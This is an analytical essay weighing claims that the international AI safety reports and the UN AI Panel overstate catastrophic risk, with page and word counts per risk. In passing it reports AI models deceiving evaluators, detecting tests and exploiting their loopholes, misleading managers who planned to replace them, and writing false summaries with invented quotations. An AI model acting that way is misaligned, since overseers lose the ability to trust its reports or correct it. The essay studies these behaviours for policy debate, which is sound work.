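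These are good questions, and in 2023 they had few good answers. Researchers can't run an experiment on human extinction, but they can test for the abilities and behaviour that a catastrophe would require, such as whether a model deceives its evaluators or helps a beginner with dangerous laboratory work. If increasingly capable models still didn't do such things, the worry would weaken. Bengio now says that the evidence has strengthened it. "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year", he says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second full safety report. He was referring to early signs of deception and cheating, and to models that notice when someone is testing them. These findings don't show that extinction is likely, but they do answer Andreessen's complaint that the hypothesis has no connection to evidence.

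Sacks, unlike Andreessen, named a prediction that he thought had already failed. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "doomer narratives" had assumed a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves every rival far behind. Instead, he said, the best models from several companies were performing about equally well. That was a fair point against one scenario, but it has little bearing on misuse. Misuse gets harder to prevent when more companies have equally powerful models, because a criminal needs only one with poor safeguards. Competition may also encourage companies to rush their safety tests.

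### Do the warnings protect big companies?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry, or a few firms in it, gets rules that serve its interests and harm the public's. According to *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, this can happen when companies lobby for favourable rules, or when officials lack technical knowledge and come to rely on a small circle of industry experts. The committee adds that groupthink can have similar effects even if nobody intends it.

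Applied to AI, the argument is that leading companies warn that their technology could be catastrophic, and frightened governments respond with licences, compulsory tests and liability. A company with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department but a start-up with twelve employees can't, so the rules keep out competitors and leave the market to the companies that gave the warnings. Andreessen Horowitz told the committee that governments must not let large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk".

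Andreessen's 2023 essay applies an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to AI. When American states banned alcohol, Baptists supported the bans because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers benefited because the bans removed their legal competitors. On this view, many people who warn about AI are sincere, as the Baptists were, but others benefit, as the bootleggers did. The analogy could therefore apply to the assessments even if every author were sincere.

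Others are blunter about motives. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model for largely automated espionage. When a senator responded with alarm, LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him and sought to regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun has also told people to ignore company chiefs' forecasts of mass job losses, because executives have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (quoted in Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, 2026).

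Huang says he doesn't know what the motives are, but he is suspicious of them. In September 2026 he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He suggested to CBS that AI companies want governments to free them from existing laws, not to pass more.

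That is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Both claims could be true if a company wanted a new licensing system that also shielded it from ordinary lawsuits. But the theory that companies frighten the public to get regulation, escape it or sell security software is hard to disprove, because almost anything they do would fit it. Examining whom particular rules burden is more useful.

Some of the rules don't fit the theory well. California's SB 53, a transparency and safety law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, far above what a start-up with twelve employees earns. Sacks's complaint about many states passing different laws is more serious, since small firms would struggle to follow them all, but a single federal law could address this.

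The argument is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers can't control how people use them, so strict liability for misuse could stop developers of any size from publishing them. Start-ups and universities that build on free models would then lose them, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed models. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took this possibility seriously, but also pointed out that the open side has its own lobbyists. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had formed one industry body, while Meta and IBM backed another that favoured openness.

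The capture argument needs more evidence than this to count against the international assessments. They don't propose licences or any other rules, and they treat the power of large AI companies as a risk in itself. When Bengio presented the safety report's concerns to the Security Council, the first of the three risks he discussed was the concentration of markets and power in a few companies or countries. Someone promoting the leading companies' interests would be unlikely to start there. A government could still use the reports to justify bad rules, and the assessments would be at fault if they exaggerated the danger or ignored the benefits of open models.

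### The cost of going slowly

A different objection applies even to rules that treat every company equally. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen wrote that AI could prevent many deaths from disease and accidents, so people will die if it is slowed down. He called letting those deaths happen "a form of murder". He also said that the ideas behind a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society include existential risk, "tech ethics", sustainability and risk management, so he opposes the ethics researchers as well as the people they criticise.

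The underlying point is sound, though few people would accept the word "murder". If a safety rule delays a good cancer drug by a year, patients die who would have lived, and nobody counts them because nobody knows who they are. An assessment that described only risks would leave out the benefits, which governments also need to know. This is a fair reason to prefer the UN Panel's mandate, which covers opportunities as well as risks, to the safety report's concentration on risk.

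The manifesto is wrong to count only the deaths that delay would cause. The expected benefits of speed must be weighed against the expected harm, and a catastrophe may be permanent, while a delayed drug still arrives. The harm from delay also depends on what a government delays. It could require tests of the few most capable models without holding up a hospital's software for reading X-rays.

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) warns that fear could do to AI what it did to nuclear power, which he describes as a source of abundance that countries abandoned for decades. Nuclear power does show that exaggerated fear can do harm, since many countries burned coal instead. But nuclear operators have to show regulators how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and Russell told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the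 developers of large language models could not do this. The comparison therefore supports both a calmer tone and stricter tests than AI companies face now.

Kratsios says that a lack of public trust is one of two things limiting the use of AI in America, and that earning trust requires policies to protect the public. Honest information about risks could therefore speed up adoption. But Huang worries that an overreaction in Washington would slow adoption and weaken America's competitive position. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people think the information is accurate.

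### What did the House of Lords committee ask for?

Critics of AI safety policy can cite the Lords committee as neutral support, since it had no product to sell and heard 41 expert witnesses. It wrote that the British government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and called for more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term risks. It also said that fears of existential risk were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

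The committee published its findings in February 2024, three months before the interim safety report, so it can't have been judging any international assessment. It was criticising the government that had just commissioned one. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, had made a similar complaint, calling Britain's emphasis on existential risk an "expedient but misguided path", according to Woollacott in *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*.

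The committee's full findings on risk are a long way from Huang's position. The committee thought it "almost certain" that no existential risk would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within ten, but accepted that the chance was above zero. It judged a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage, unlikely within three years, but said that nobody could rule one out and that there were no agreed warning signs. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how such a catastrophe might happen "as an immediate priority". It also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it thought relying on companies' promises would be naive.

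Some of the committee's reasons for confidence are now dated. Russell had told it that language models couldn't yet make and carry out the long-term plans needed to overcome human resistance. He also could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to solve this. AI agents now carry out much longer tasks than they did in 2024, as the OpenAI incident of 2026 showed. The committee's ten-year forecast may still prove correct, but its claim that current systems lacked the necessary abilities needs rechecking.

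Its recommendation to rebalance is easier to defend. The committee wanted faster action on cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation, and better safeguards against discrimination. A government can do all that and prepare for catastrophes too. The two would conflict only if the government lacked the money or officials' time for both, and the committee did not show that it did.

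### Washington and the international bodies

The American government's objections are the only ones aimed at the institutions that produce assessments, and they began before the UN Panel had any members. In September 2025, at the same Security Council meeting that Bengio addressed, Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI. He then described "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" as dangers to progress, and the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It* records almost the same words. Kratsios was objecting to a range of political concerns, and he offered no evidence about AI in particular.

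In early February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published the second full safety report, backed by some 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union. The United States did not back it, although its Department of Commerce had backed the first. Bengio confirmed that American officials had given feedback on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version.

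Nobody outside the government knows the reason for the refusal, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's question about it. Officials may have disliked the report's contents, or the refusal may have been part of a general retreat from international agreements, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The refusal therefore can't be cited as a scientific verdict on the report or assumed to be purely political. It had no effect on the text, which doesn't require any government's approval.

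On 12 February the UN General Assembly voted on the members of the Panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote, which Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, said she regretted. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Desmarais identifies her as Lauren Lovelace and notes that two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still have seats on the Panel.

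The vote was 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, whose links to a large state-owned bank it saw as a possible conflict of interest, a concern unrelated to Washington's. Britain supported the Panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. For anyone worried about bias, asking for such procedures is more useful than asking for the Panel to be abolished.

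Eight days later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Kratsios came closer to alleging alarmism. He said that too many international forums, including the Global Dialogue, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He also argued that "focusing AI policy on safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. But the Global Dialogue did not hold its first session until July, and the UN Panel had not yet met or published anything, so he can't have been judging the Panel's findings.

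The case against international governance is about sovereignty. Kratsios argues that AI policy must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that central control of AI could become a tool of tyranny. That argument, if right, would apply equally to a UN report that found AI perfectly safe. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that scepticism about the risks makes the position easier to hold. A government that expected a worldwide catastrophe would find it harder to insist that each country should handle AI alone.

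The objection also conflates assessing AI with governing it. The UN Panel can't regulate anybody or even recommend policies. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs argued in July that recommendations would politicise their evidence. Still, Washington has some reason to suspect that assessment leads to governance. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who proposed the Panel's members, opened the July session in Geneva by calling for a global system to govern AI.

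Guterres spoke in New Delhi on the same day as Kratsios. "The message is simple: less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence," he said, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). He argued that science-led governance is "not a brake on progress", because governments that understand the risks can replace rough measures with rules that fit those risks. Common Dreams (2026) also quotes him as saying that no nation can fully grasp the implications of AI on its own.

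This is a good answer to the fear of clumsy regulation, because a minister who knows which systems are dangerous can restrict only those instead of all of them. But it works only if the assessments are accurate, since an alarmist report would produce the rules that Kratsios fears. It also doesn't settle the argument about sovereignty. A country could use the UN's evidence and still make every decision itself, which would give the US government most of what it says it wants.

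The United States has been less absolute in practice than in its speeches. It endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests this means the country may accept voluntary, non-binding international cooperation. The US also sent a White House adviser to the Geneva meeting, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

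At home, the administration treats some of the risks in the safety report as serious enough to act on. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a classified process for deciding which frontier models need special attention. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licences and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. A month earlier, the government's AI testing centre had announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

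## How much of each report is about catastrophe?

Kratsios complained that international forums on AI keep up an atmosphere of fear. Tucker and colleagues asked why the UN Panel gives catastrophic risk more attention than structural inequality. Both complaints are about emphasis, which anyone can roughly check by counting pages and words.

### Pages per risk in the safety report

The table covers the risk chapters of three reports by Bengio and colleagues: the interim report of 2024, the first full report of 2025 and the 2026 edition. A section's length is the next section's starting page minus its own. In 2026, for example, loss of control starts on page 76 and the next section on page 84, which makes 8 pages. The count leaves out two passages that concern many risks at once: five pages on cross-cutting risk factors in 2024 and eight on open-weight models in 2025. A dash means that the edition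 has no separate section on the subject.

| Risk | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content, fraud and sexual imagery | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable products | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 2 | 8 | – |
| Loss of control | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Global AI divide | 1 | 4 | – |
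| Market concentration | 1 | 5 | – |
| Environment | 1 | 11 | – |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 | – |
| Copyright | 2 | 5 | – |
| Human autonomy | – | – | 7 |
| **Total** | **22** | **87** | **51** |

Sections can start halfway down a page, so each figure may be wrong by almost a page in either direction. This matters much more for 2024, when most sections were only a page or two long, than for 2025. The layout also changed between editions, so shares of each report are safer to compare than page counts.

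Loss of control took up 14% of the risk pages in 2024, 11% in 2025 and 16% in 2026. In the 2024 interim report, it got as many pages as the labour market. The longest section in 2025 was about the environment, which counts against the claim that the first full report neglected present harms. Loss of control was the longest section in 2026, by only one page.

Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks could also lead to a catastrophe. Adding them brings the share to 27% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 43% in 2026. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so someone could regard these as mainly a present harm and leave them out, which gives 23%, 22% and 29%. On either count, most of the risk pages in every edition cover other risks, so the crude version of the charge is wrong.

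The overall share given to catastrophic risks jumped in 2026 only because the report cut its sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, the global AI divide and market concentration. Without those six subjects, the 2025 risk chapter would have had 49 pages, of which loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks would have filled 26, or 53%. In 2026 they filled only 43%, mainly because the report added seven pages on human autonomy. Critics should therefore direct their complaint at the decision to cut those sections.

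### The UN Panel's seven domains

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by contrast, organised the main findings of its July 2026 report into seven domains, mostly areas of life such as health or the economy. None of the domains is devoted to catastrophe. The same counting rule gives 18 pages for this report. The last column of the table shows where the Panel covers the four subjects that the safety report says it dropped.

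| Domain | Pages | Catastrophic risks | Bias, environment, privacy, copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | 4 | self-improving AI, as a long-term prospect | hardly any |
| Science, health, education, agriculture | 2 | none | none |
| Economy | 1 | none | copyright, in half a sentence |
| Security, systems and environment | 3 | cyberattacks, loss of control, biological threats | environment, in one paragraph |
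| Human rights, information, democracy | 3 | none | privacy and discrimination |
| Culture, autonomy, child safety | 2 | none | bias between languages and cultures; privacy |
| Management and governance | 3 | control of autonomous systems, briefly | none |

The security domain makes up only 17% of these pages, and not all of it is about catastrophe. About half is a box on software flaws that AI models have found. One flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty code 5 million times without detecting it. Developers of the Firefox web browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel warns that attackers could use the same abilities, but defenders used them in these examples.

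Biological weapons get even less space. The Panel mentions them in a phrase in that box and again in a list of gaps in the evidence. There it writes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". The safety report has seven pages on the subject. The Panel's mandate excludes military uses, which may explain part of the difference.

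Before it turns to the seven domains, the Panel's report has 13 pages of findings that cut across them. Five of these pages are about the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries, the languages that AI serves badly, and the gap between countries that can shape the technology and those that can't. The section on AI agents, which contains the main discussion of loss of control, is one page long. Tucker and colleagues are right that the report is mostly about the most general and capable systems, as the Panel states. But the page count contradicts their claim that catastrophic risk gets more attention than structural inequality.

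### What page counts miss

A page count can't measure how carefully a report hedges, because a page that explains why a danger is unlikely counts the same as a page that warns about one. In the summary of the interim report, for example, most of the paragraph on biological weapons explains how weak the evidence was in 2024.

Section titles also don't show whether the harm has already happened. The 2026 safety report's summary of cyberattacks is largely about the present. Bengio and colleagues write there that criminal groups and state-linked attackers are using general-purpose AI, and that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition. They describe no comparable attack with biological weapons. Their evidence on that risk is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such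 weapons. On loss of control, they write that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. The three subjects therefore range from documented crime to a possible future danger, and grouping them as "catastrophe" makes the 43% seem more speculative than it is.

The sections also overlap. A figure in the 2026 section on manipulation shows a model misleading its supposed managers after reading that they plan to replace it, which is effectively a loss-of-control scenario. The true share is therefore a little higher.

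The length of a section doesn't reliably show how bad the harm would be. A familiar problem with a large literature, such as bias, can take many pages to describe even if no single case is a disaster, while a severe danger that researchers know little about may take only two pages.

### The executive summaries

Even if a report's risk chapter is balanced, its summary could leave readers with a lopsided impression. The next table gives the word count of the paragraph that introduces each risk in the safety report's executive summaries.

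| Edition | Position of loss of control | Loss of control, share of words | Loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks, share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7th of 13 | 11% | 31% |
| 2025 | 7th of 13 | 10% | 27% |
| 2026 | 6th of 8 | 17% | 42% |

These shares are close to those in the page counts, so the summaries don't give catastrophe more weight than the chapters do. The order of the risks is little guide to their importance. All three editions cover malicious use first, then malfunctions, then systemic risks, and loss of control always comes last among the malfunctions.

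Another page in the 2026 edition, just before the executive summary, fits the critics' charge better. It lists seven key developments since the previous report. Three are about danger: AI's growing usefulness for making biological weapons, its use in real cyberattacks, and models' ability to detect when they are being tested. The list omits fraud, sexual imagery and any harm to workers, although the chapter on risks has news about some of these, such as a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

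The equivalent page in 2025 was more balanced. Bengio and his co-authors began with well-established harms, including scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable answers and breaches of privacy. They then turned to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, as risks for which evidence was "gradually emerging". A minister who read only the first few pages of each edition would have got a noticeably narrower picture of AI's harms from the 2026 edition.

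The UN Panel's summary is the clearest case of catastrophe getting more room in the summary than in the body. Its passage on risks has three paragraphs and 315 words:

- The first paragraph, of 128 words, is about harms that are already happening, such as AI-generated images of child abuse and deaths linked to flattering chatbots.
- The second starts with the warning that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". At 146 words, or 46% of the passage, it is the longest.
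- The third, of 41 words, is about the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries.

The second paragraph covers more than catastrophes in the usual sense, since its examples of misuse include fraud and financial manipulation. But most of it is about AI agents that break their instructions or mislead their evaluators, a subject that takes up a small part of the report. Tucker and colleagues would have had a strong case if they had limited their complaint to the summary.

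The publicity gave the same impression. In the press release for the July report, Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause "catastrophic harm", and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted him at length. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, warned in the same release that humanity would not realise AI's potential gains if it stayed on its present course. She was talking about who benefits from AI, which is closer to the subject of most of the report. The UN Panel says on its web page for the report that the "central warning" is that safeguards can't keep pace with capabilities.

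### What the 2026 safety report dropped

The critics' best evidence is that the 2026 report narrowed its scope. It dropped the sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, which had filled a third of the risk pages in 2025 (29 of 87). It also dropped the sections on the global AI divide and market concentration, which had filled another nine pages, although the footnote on the narrower scope doesn't mention them. Together, the six subjects had made up 44% of the 2025 risk chapter.

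The cuts also affected the sections on remedies. The interim report had about three pages on technical methods for making AI fairer and two on methods for protecting privacy. The 2025 report had six pages on privacy. The 2026 report's chapter on managing risks has no section on either topic, and 12 of its 50 pages are about technical safeguards and monitoring for general-purpose models.

Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for the narrower scope. The first is that a narrower report complements other assessments, above all the UN Panel's. The second is that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier of AI, where uncertainty is high. They connect the second reason with what they call the *evidence dilemma*, in which a government that acts early may choose measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act too late. They argue that this dilemma is "most acute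 where scientific understanding is thinnest".

The first reason depended on the UN Panel, whose priorities nobody could know when the safety report came out in early February 2026. The panel had no members then, and its own report was five months away. In the meantime, governments could still consult the safety report's 2025 edition, whose pages on bias had probably aged less than its pages on cyberattacks.

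By July it was possible to see how much of the dropped material the UN Panel had picked up:

- **The AI divide and market concentration** are covered well. The Panel reports, for example, that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13.
- **Bias** is covered unevenly. The Panel is good on language. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Discrimination against women and racial minorities gets a few general sentences, with no figures for how often AI systems cause it.
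- **Privacy** appears in several places, mostly in connection with surveillance and the intimate things people tell AI companions. The 2025 safety report was more concerned with models that leak their training data, which the Panel mentions only in passing.
- **The environment** goes from 11 pages in the 2025 safety report to one paragraph and an entry in the list of evidence gaps. The Panel names energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste, but gives no amount for any of them.
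- **Copyright** comes up twice, once as a legal question that investors would like settled and once in a list of laws that may need to adapt.

The UN Panel intends to publish shorter briefs on particular subjects, and the environment is first on its list of examples. But the first brief, published in September, was about loss of control, which already had the longest section in the safety report. The OpenAI incident gave the Panel a good reason to deal with that subject quickly. The UN innovation network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, from November, summarises a later Panel brief about what countries need to benefit from AI. That brief adds to the Panel's work on the AI divide and notes that people can get around safety protections more easily in some less-used languages. Neither of the Panel's briefs makes up for the lost pages on copyright or the environment.

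So the division of labour has worked for only some subjects. For example, an official who wants an international scientific assessment of AI and copyright has to go back to the 2025 report.

The second reason, uncertainty, fits some of the cuts better than others. Bias is well established even in models far from the frontier, so there is a case for leaving it to others. But the UN Panel lists the environment among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, because nobody has standard ways to measure AI's environmental effects over its whole life cycle. Growing demand for computing power at the frontier also drives those effects. The environment therefore met the writers' own test as well as several subjects they kept.

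They didn't apply the test strictly to the subjects they kept, either. Fraud and sexual deepfakes are well documented and don't require the most advanced models, yet still get five pages. Those pages cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent, and describe pupils who use "nudify" apps on their classmates. Labour markets also get five pages, down from nine. A new section on human autonomy covers people who lose the habit of thinking critically when they rely on AI, and companion apps with tens of millions of users. Together with unreliable products and manipulation, these subjects fill 29 of the 51 pages on risks. The 2026 report therefore hasn't given up on present harms, though critics can fairly say that it leaves out important ones.

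### What would the right weight be?

Judging whether 43% is too much or too little requires a standard for what the share should be. At least three are reasonable: the harm a risk is causing now, the harm it can be expected to cause, and the harm better-informed governments could prevent.

A harm that has never happened can have a higher expected cost than one that happens every year, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI-enabled fraud costs the world $2 billion a year and will cost the same next year. Suppose also that a pandemic started with AI's help has never happened, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening next year, and would cost $10 trillion. The pandemic's expected cost next year is then $10 billion, five times that of the fraud.

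The third standard requires a guess about what better information would achieve. Suppose police and banks know little about how AI fraud works, and a good report would help them prevent 30% of it. A public report can add less on pandemics, since much of the relevant research is classified, as Bengio pointed out in 2025. Suppose it would reduce their expected cost by 2%.

| Standard | Fraud | Pandemic | Comes first |
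|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm | $2 billion | $0 | fraud |
| Expected harm next year | $2 billion | $10 billion | pandemic |
| Harm that better information would prevent | 30% of $2 billion = $600 million | 2% of $10 billion = $200 million | fraud |

A report that allocated its pages in proportion to present harm would have none on the pandemic. Allocating them by expected harm would result in five pages on the pandemic for every page on fraud, while allocating them by the value of information would result in three pages on fraud for every page on the pandemic.

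Most AI ethics researchers lean towards the first standard. The harm it counts can be observed, and often falls on poor people and minorities, whom others easily overlook. But it gives no weight to a type of disaster until one has happened, which is too late if the disaster is a pandemic. It also depends on what gets measured, and a sum of money captures very little of what a sexual deepfake does to a schoolgirl.

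Expected harm avoids the first of these faults but depends on a probability that nobody knows. In the example, the pandemic no longer ranks first if its chance is below one in 5,000, and no researcher can currently tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 for such an event. Someone like Huang, who puts the chance of the worst outcomes at zero, will always find the pages on them excessive, while someone who puts it at one in a hundred will wonder why those pages don't make up most of the report.

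The safety report's argument about the evidence dilemma comes closest to the third standard, which seems the best of the three for a document meant to inform governments. However much space a report gives to a harm, it helps only if it changes what somebody does. But this standard doesn't automatically favour frontier risks, although the report's argument suggests it does. Poor understanding of a subject is a reason to write about it only if a report can improve that understanding or help governments act sensibly without it. In the example, the pandemic moves ahead of fraud if better information would cut the pandemic's expected cost by more than 6% instead of 2%. A chapter that told governments which laboratory steps AI does and doesn't make easier might well achieve that, but one that told them only that experts disagree probably wouldn't.

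## Is the wording of the reports alarmist?

A report can give each risk a fair number of pages and still frighten readers more than the evidence justifies. Loss of control is the best subject to check for this. Experts disagree sharply about it and had little direct evidence when the first reports came out, so any exaggeration is likely to appear there.

### What do the reports claim about loss of control?

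Bengio's 2024 interim report makes few claims about loss of control and qualifies nearly all of them. It calls the risk from then-current systems "negligible". Its case for worrying about later systems rests partly on mathematical versions of Russell's point about the coffee robot, in which agents with many different goals also tend to gather resources. The report cautions that these models may not apply, because most assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have a lot of influence over what a system aims for. It notes that some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and some see it as a low-likelihood risk that is severe enough to deserve attention. It also says that there is no agreed method for estimating the likelihood and that expert opinion can't replace the missing research.

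The section in the 2025 report is more than twice as long and has a clearer argument. An AI system would actively escape control only if it had the necessary abilities and used them. Bengio lists ten abilities that researchers have proposed, including deception, persuasion and self-copying, and writes that existing systems can't undermine human control. He considers it unlikely that systems will gain such abilities within several years unless progress is extremely rapid, in which case he can't rule it out.

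Whether a system would use the abilities depends on how its training turns out, and Bengio describes two experiments in which training went wrong. In one, people with too little time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write convincing but false ones, some with invented quotations. In the other, researchers rewarded a program for picking up a coin that always lay in the same spot in a video game. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the old spot. Neither system was dangerous, and Bengio calls the evidence "mixed" on whether such faults will become easier or harder to fix. He also explains that "scheming" and similar words describe only what a system does and don't imply that it thinks like a person, which partly answers Salvaggio's complaint about such language.

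The 2026 edition keeps the judgement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but its opening pages raise a doubt about the tests behind such judgements. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI hedges much less. It writes in its July report that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they gain more agency, and that current oversight can't adequately manage this. The paragraph cites no source and gives no starting level, so a reader can't tell whether the risk is growing from one in a million or from one in ten. A little later, the Panel adds that companies' use of AI to write code may speed up progress and make loss of control more likely. Its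 only hint of disagreement is that it attributes the forecast of faster progress to "some forecasters".

| | Safety report, 2024 | Safety report, 2025 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems | risk "negligible" | can't undermine human control | some agents already violate instructions |
| Future likelihood | implausible, likely or low, depending on the expert | implausible, likely or modest, depending on the expert | "grows significantly" |
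| Disagreement | "highly contentious" | "particularly contested" | almost none recorded |
| Gaps in the evidence | no agreed method, little research | a list that covers most steps of the argument | not in the Panel's list of gaps |

The Panel's list of gaps includes biological weapons, and it should have included loss of control too. The Panel offers the list only as examples, so it isn't claiming that the science of loss of control is settled. Haste may partly explain the omission. Maria Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

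### Counting the words

The next table shows how often some telling words occur. The words were counted by eye, so the figures for common ones may be off by one or two. The 2024 and 2025 figures cover the section on loss of control, including headings, tables and quotations but not references. The UN Panel's July report has no such section, so its column covers the main text.

| Word | 2024 | 2025 | UN Panel |
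|---|---|---|---|
| "extinction" | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| "existential" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| "could", "may" or "might" | 16 | 29 | not counted |

Roughly one word in a hundred in the 2024 section, which has about 1,500 words, is "could", "may" or "might". The 2025 section uses the phrase "no consensus" once, about which combination of abilities would be enough to escape control. The 2024 section doesn't use the phrase, but in it Bengio calls the risk or its likelihood "highly contentious" three times in three pages.

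The increase in uses of "extinction" is less alarming than it looks, because Bengio repeats nearly the same phrase, about the "marginalisation or extinction" of humanity, in the summary box, in the opening paragraph and twice in the passage on consequences. The fifth use is in a quotation. He presents extinction as a possibility that some experts take seriously, never as his own forecast. He uses "catastrophic" mostly in caveats. In both years he writes that losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic, and compares it to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. In 2025 he adds that researchers have described the route from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

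Word counts are a crude test of alarmism, though. The 2025 section uses "extinction" five times, but nothing in it is as one-sided as the unsourced sentence about a growing risk from the UN Panel, which never uses the word.

### The Irish dissent

The best-known complaint about tone came from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, his country's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. He used his right to have a differing view noted in the 2024 report, whose general tone he found "excessively negative". He accepted that the writers say the future isn't fixed, but thought their language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak "no matter what steps are taken". He worried that policymakers would take such a report less seriously.

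He was the only one of 32 nominees whose view was noted. The others may have disagreed with him, or may have agreed but not bothered to say so, so the number is weak evidence either way.

He had a point. Bengio writes three times in the interim report that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but his account of the remedies is discouraging. He says that every technical method has limitations, that techniques for explaining a model's outputs are "severely limited", and that attackers can usually get around safeguards with low to moderate effort. The report's scope made this worse. It did not set out to assess benefits in full, and it excluded policy measures, so a minister would have learned that society's choices matter a great deal but not which ones might help.

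Seoighe's second note would have helped with this. He asked later editions to cover regulation that could reduce harm to society, and called the lack of human rights assessments before a system goes into use a "significant omission". He also wanted more on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. These concerns are close to those of the AI ethics researchers, so he was not simply asking for less worry about AI.

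### Other evidence for the critics

In the conclusion of the interim report, Bengio writes that the precautionary principle implies an "urgent need" to build consensus and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. The principle holds that when serious harm is possible, people shouldn't wait for certainty before acting. This is a value judgement that no experiment can settle, and many people reject it or accept only a weak form of it. It doesn't belong in a scientific review that is supposed to stay neutral on policy. However, the action Bengio calls for is mild, and someone who thought loss of control far-fetched could still support more research.

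The UN Panel goes further, calling AI agents "a step change that demands action". It says the "most urgent" change in governance is to regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people, rather than individual pieces of content. At the launch Ressa described this as the report's "strongest directional claim", while both co-chairs told reporters that the Panel doesn't make recommendations.

A small change in wording between the 2024 and 2025 safety reports also favours the critics. The 2024 report described a group of experts as seeing loss of control as a "low-likelihood" risk, and the 2025 report changed this to "modest-likelihood". Bengio doesn't explain the change or cite a survey for either term. He does report "modest" advances in the relevant abilities during those months, but that isn't evidence that the experts had changed their minds.

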